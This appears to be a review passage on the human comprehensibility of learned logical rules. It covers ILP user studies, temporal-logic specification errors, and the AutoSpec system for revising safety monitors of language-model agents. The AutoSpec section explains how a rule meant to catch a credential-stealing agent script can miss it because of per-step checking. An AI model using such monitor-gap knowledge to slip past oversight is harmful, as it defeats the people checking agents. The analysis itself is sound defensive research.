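In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that he called "ultra-strong". To meet it, a program must teach a person what it has learned, and that person must then do better than someone who studied only the examples. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) made this measurable by defining the comprehensibility of a logic program as how accurately, on average, people classify new cases after briefly studying the program.

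In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read four short programs about a family tree. All had taken at least one course in Prolog. The programs defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", but called each relation `p`. One version of "grandparent" was:

`p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).`

Two more rules defined `p1` as "father or mother". The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give it a meaningful name.

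| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score with a wrong name | Average for all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The shortest program is not always the easiest to understand, which matters because ILP systems usually prefer short hypotheses. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules, or three with the help of `p1`, while "ancestor" takes four. Yet the students did much worse on "ancestor", which is defined in terms of itself, so a reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly. (Everyone saw this program last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.)

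Students who named a program correctly also answered more questions correctly. Naming may have helped them, or they may already have understood the program better. In a pilot study, some students wrote down names before answering the questions without being told to, which suggests that they found names useful. This is a problem for predicates that a program invents, because names like `inv_1` don't describe what the predicates mean.

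The second experiment disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictitious chemistry. Participants couldn't work out the relation from examples, but they could correctly apply the definition that the ILP system Metagol had learned. This is good evidence that ILP can find rules that people miss but can use. However, participants only had to apply a correct rule, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise an incorrect one.

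How rules fit together also affects how well people understand them. According to Muggleton and colleagues, a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described the classes three times more accurately from decision sets, in which each rule applies independently, than from decision lists, in which a rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. ILASP's headless rules are similar to a decision set, since each one forbids something regardless of the others.

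### Explanations that make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that learned rules can also reduce people's performance. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players win by taking three territories on one island or three with the same resource. The ILP system MIPlain learned rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves.

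The two-move rule is short. The player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs, so the player wins on the next move. The three-move rule builds on this one and has seven clauses when written out in full.

The main analysis covered 58 online participants whose initial scores were close to average. All practised on nine questions and saw which answers were right. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, which Ai and colleagues had adapted by hand from the learned rules. Everyone then answered 15 questions about which move to make.

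The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who had seen them did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, their performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Because the experiment tested three kinds of position, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.017, which only the harmful effect meets. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps partly because many adults already played well.

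Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". A rule must be small enough for a person to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. They estimated from participants' descriptions of their strategies that online participants could learn roughly two clauses and university students roughly four. The three-move rule exceeds both limits. However, the limits and the harmful effect come from the same experiments, and only one rule was too long, so the explanation needs an independent test.

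The limit may also be less strict for someone checking an agent, who can look at the rules instead of remembering them. The order of teaching can help people who do need to learn the rules. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught novices merge sort and found that they understood it better when the concepts became gradually more complex.

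### Spotting a faulty rule

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a rule is good enough. They first searched for papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, explainable or transparent. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

They then recruited 62 people, including members of the public and researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team, whose players never moved. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For each one, participants chose between three answers:

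- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plans satisfy the specification but lose.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, and errors of the second kind are the most dangerous for a person checking an agent.

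Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop there. Consider this specification for a player who starts at home:

`F flag and F home`

The specification requires the player to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. The player is already at home on the first step, so a plan that ends at the flag satisfies it, though a reader will probably imagine the player fetching the flag and returning. The *ILCL* formula that a robot satisfied immediately by starting in a red region had a similar problem.

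Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English version. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but all the specifications tested were fairly short. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

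These specifications were harder to judge than a ban on a single action because participants had to consider every possible plan, so the results don't mean that people would miss an error like `:- go(west).`. Baert and colleagues noticed that the formula from their decision tree included a doubtful ban on using an empty right-hand lane, but they were experts examining their own system.

Familiar names can hide errors too. Siu and colleagues discuss Rick Vinter's research on computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to real things, the computer scientists tended to rely on informal assumptions about those things instead of reasoning from the specification. In Baert's transfer test, a reader would naturally assume that `beforeJunction` referred to cells before the junction, but two of its four definitions pointed to an off-road corner.

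Training has not yet solved the problem. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which people take part in the lesson. Accuracy was 65 per cent (standard deviation 15 points) and did not differ significantly between people who had no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. Active learning therefore doesn't explain why accuracy was higher than in 2023.

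A more promising approach may be to show people examples of what a rule permits. Siu and colleagues recommend this, and *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that does it. The user writes a formula, looks at examples that illustrate its meaning, and revises the formula if they don't match what was intended. The tool's developers found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but this is their own impression, not the result of a trial.

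In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the teacher doesn't have to read formulas, only label runs and answer questions in ordinary language. In the room with three routes, a person who knew what the robot was supposed to do could choose between the red and wet rules by answering a question about tile b.

### Revising safety rules with AutoSpec

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use ILP to revise safety rules for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or moving a robot. Their system, AutoSpec, starts with rules written by experts and a set of recorded runs, or traces, that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then repeats four steps:

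1. Find the unsafe traces that the rules miss and the safe ones that they flag.
2. Use ILASP to find the smallest combination of predicates that separates the two groups.
3. Use these predicates to propose changes, such as adding a condition, an exception or an alternative.
4. Test the proposals on the labelled traces and keep the best one if it improves the rules.

In one example, the original rule flags every network call. AutoSpec first adds an exception for package managers, which download software for legitimate reasons. It then adds an alternative to catch a script that steals credentials:

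`(net_call and not pkg_mgr) or (reads_cred and ext_host)`

AutoSpec checks all the conditions in a group against the same step, which is easy to miss if you read the second part of the rule as "the agent reads credentials and contacts an external host". In this example, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another, so the rule as defined would miss the script it was meant to catch, unless one of its predicates also looked at earlier steps. Ma and colleagues present the rule as a successful repair, so even the designers of a readable rule can overlook an error in it.

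AutoSpec was tested on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. In the table, precision is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag.

| Traces | Rules | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed unsafe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Starting rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 31 | 1 |
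| Code execution | Revised rules | 0.960 | 1.000 | 2 | 0 |
| Household robots | Starting rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0 | 35 |
| Household robots | Revised rules | 0.925 | 0.942 | 4 | 3 |

The starting rules were too strict for code and too lenient for the household robots. AutoSpec corrected both problems, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Ma and colleagues say they tested the rules on traces not used to revise them, but the household figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset. For code, the figures imply 38 unsafe traces for the starting rules and 48 for the revised ones, so the two sets of rules don't seem to have had the same test.

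A separate experiment held back 30 per cent of the traces, so it is a better guide to performance on new cases. Precision was 1.000 for code and 0.800 for the robots, and recall was 0.917 for code and 0.889 for the robots.

When Ma and colleagues replaced ILASP's choice of predicates with a simpler ranking, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.98 to 0.20 for code and from 0.93 to 0.76 for the robots. These scores come from the same traces that AutoSpec used to revise the rules.

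AutoSpec's task is also easier than learning from good behaviour alone, because AutoSpec had 143 labelled unsafe traces, a set of expert rules to start from, and 16 to 24 ready-made predicates for each type of agent.

Ten practitioners with at least a year's experience of machine learning compared the revised rules with a language model that classified traces and explained its decisions. They rated both on a scale from 1 to 5:

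| Question | AutoSpec's rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is the decision to understand? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is the method to improve? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How far would you trust it in use? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The practitioners liked being able to see which predicate had triggered a decision, and they suggested exact changes to the rules. They doubted that changing the language model's instructions would fix one error without causing others. This supports the claim that rules are easier to edit.

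Ma and colleagues did not establish that the practitioners could find faulty rules. The practitioners were shown the correct label for each trace and asked for ratings, so they never had to decide whether a rule was right. Their high trust is not evidence of good judgement either, given how confident the experts in the capture-the-flag study were when they were wrong.

### What statistical methods can show instead

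Defenders of statistical methods can reply that people don't need to read a learned reward or cost function directly. Veronese and colleagues survey several tools that present an agent's decisions in other ways. One is *reward decomposition*, which divides the total reward into parts. For a robot with a penalty of 4.5 steps for crossing red, it would produce this table:

| Route | Cost of steps | Penalty for red | Total reward |
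|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −2 | −4.5 | −6.5 |
| R2 | −3 | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| R3 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

A person can see from the table that the robot avoids R1 because of the red tile, and that it would prefer R1 if R3 took more than 6.5 steps. For an agent that will cross red when the other route is long enough, this predicts behaviour better than a rule that it never crosses red. But the table is clear only because the penalty has its own name. If a neural network calculates the penalty from 121 inputs, decomposition gives the total but doesn't show which inputs caused it.

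Other tools highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision. Veronese and colleagues say these methods often require a lot of computation and are hard for non-experts to use. Another option is to extract a decision tree from a neural policy, but the person then has to check a set of rules again.

*Policy summaries* show people a small selection of an agent's behaviour, such as the situations where its choice matters most. In the room, a summary would show the robot choosing between the three routes and leave out the plain tiles that follow. Veronese and colleagues report that one such method, which emphasises critical decisions, helps users develop appropriate trust in an agent. Ai and colleagues mention another that summarises an agent's strategy in a video so that people can judge its abilities. Appropriate trust suits a checker better than high trust because it should fall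 when the agent is unreliable.

To check an inferred constraint, an observer could train a new agent under it and summarise that agent's behaviour. This would work equally well for a logical rule or a neural cost function. If people check agents mainly through such examples of behaviour, readable rules lose some of their advantage, though they would still be easier to edit. A summary can miss a rare failure, just as a reader can overlook a losing plan.

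Veronese and colleagues argue that research on explaining agents relies too heavily on user studies, whose results can vary between groups. They propose measures that don't involve users, such as the activation rate and how strongly each feature affects the agent's decisions. These measures can show whether an explanation is faithful to the agent, but not whether a person would notice that the agent has learned the wrong constraint.

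### The letter and the spirit of a norm

A person can understand a correctly stated rule and still not know when it should apply. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023) that a norm has a spirit that a rigid interpretation often misses. At Baert's priority junction, for instance, a car must stand still whenever there is a car on its right. If the other car has broken down, an agent following this rule will wait indefinitely. A human driver knows the rule is there to settle who goes first, and would carefully drive on.

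The ban on red tiles could fail in a similar way. Suppose red marks a live cable under the floor. If somebody repaints tile a grey without moving the cable, the rule `:- at(T), red(T).` will allow the robot to cross that tile. The original recordings can't reveal this problem, because the colour and the cable always occurred together. A reader who knows about the cable could replace `red` with a predicate for live cables, but nothing in the rule indicates that the cable exists.

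Arnold and Scheutz use scenarios like these to argue that reinforcement learning and other purely data-driven methods are not enough. They want agents to also use common-sense reasoning to consider what a norm is for, which would require knowledge of the norm's purpose as well as examples of people following it.
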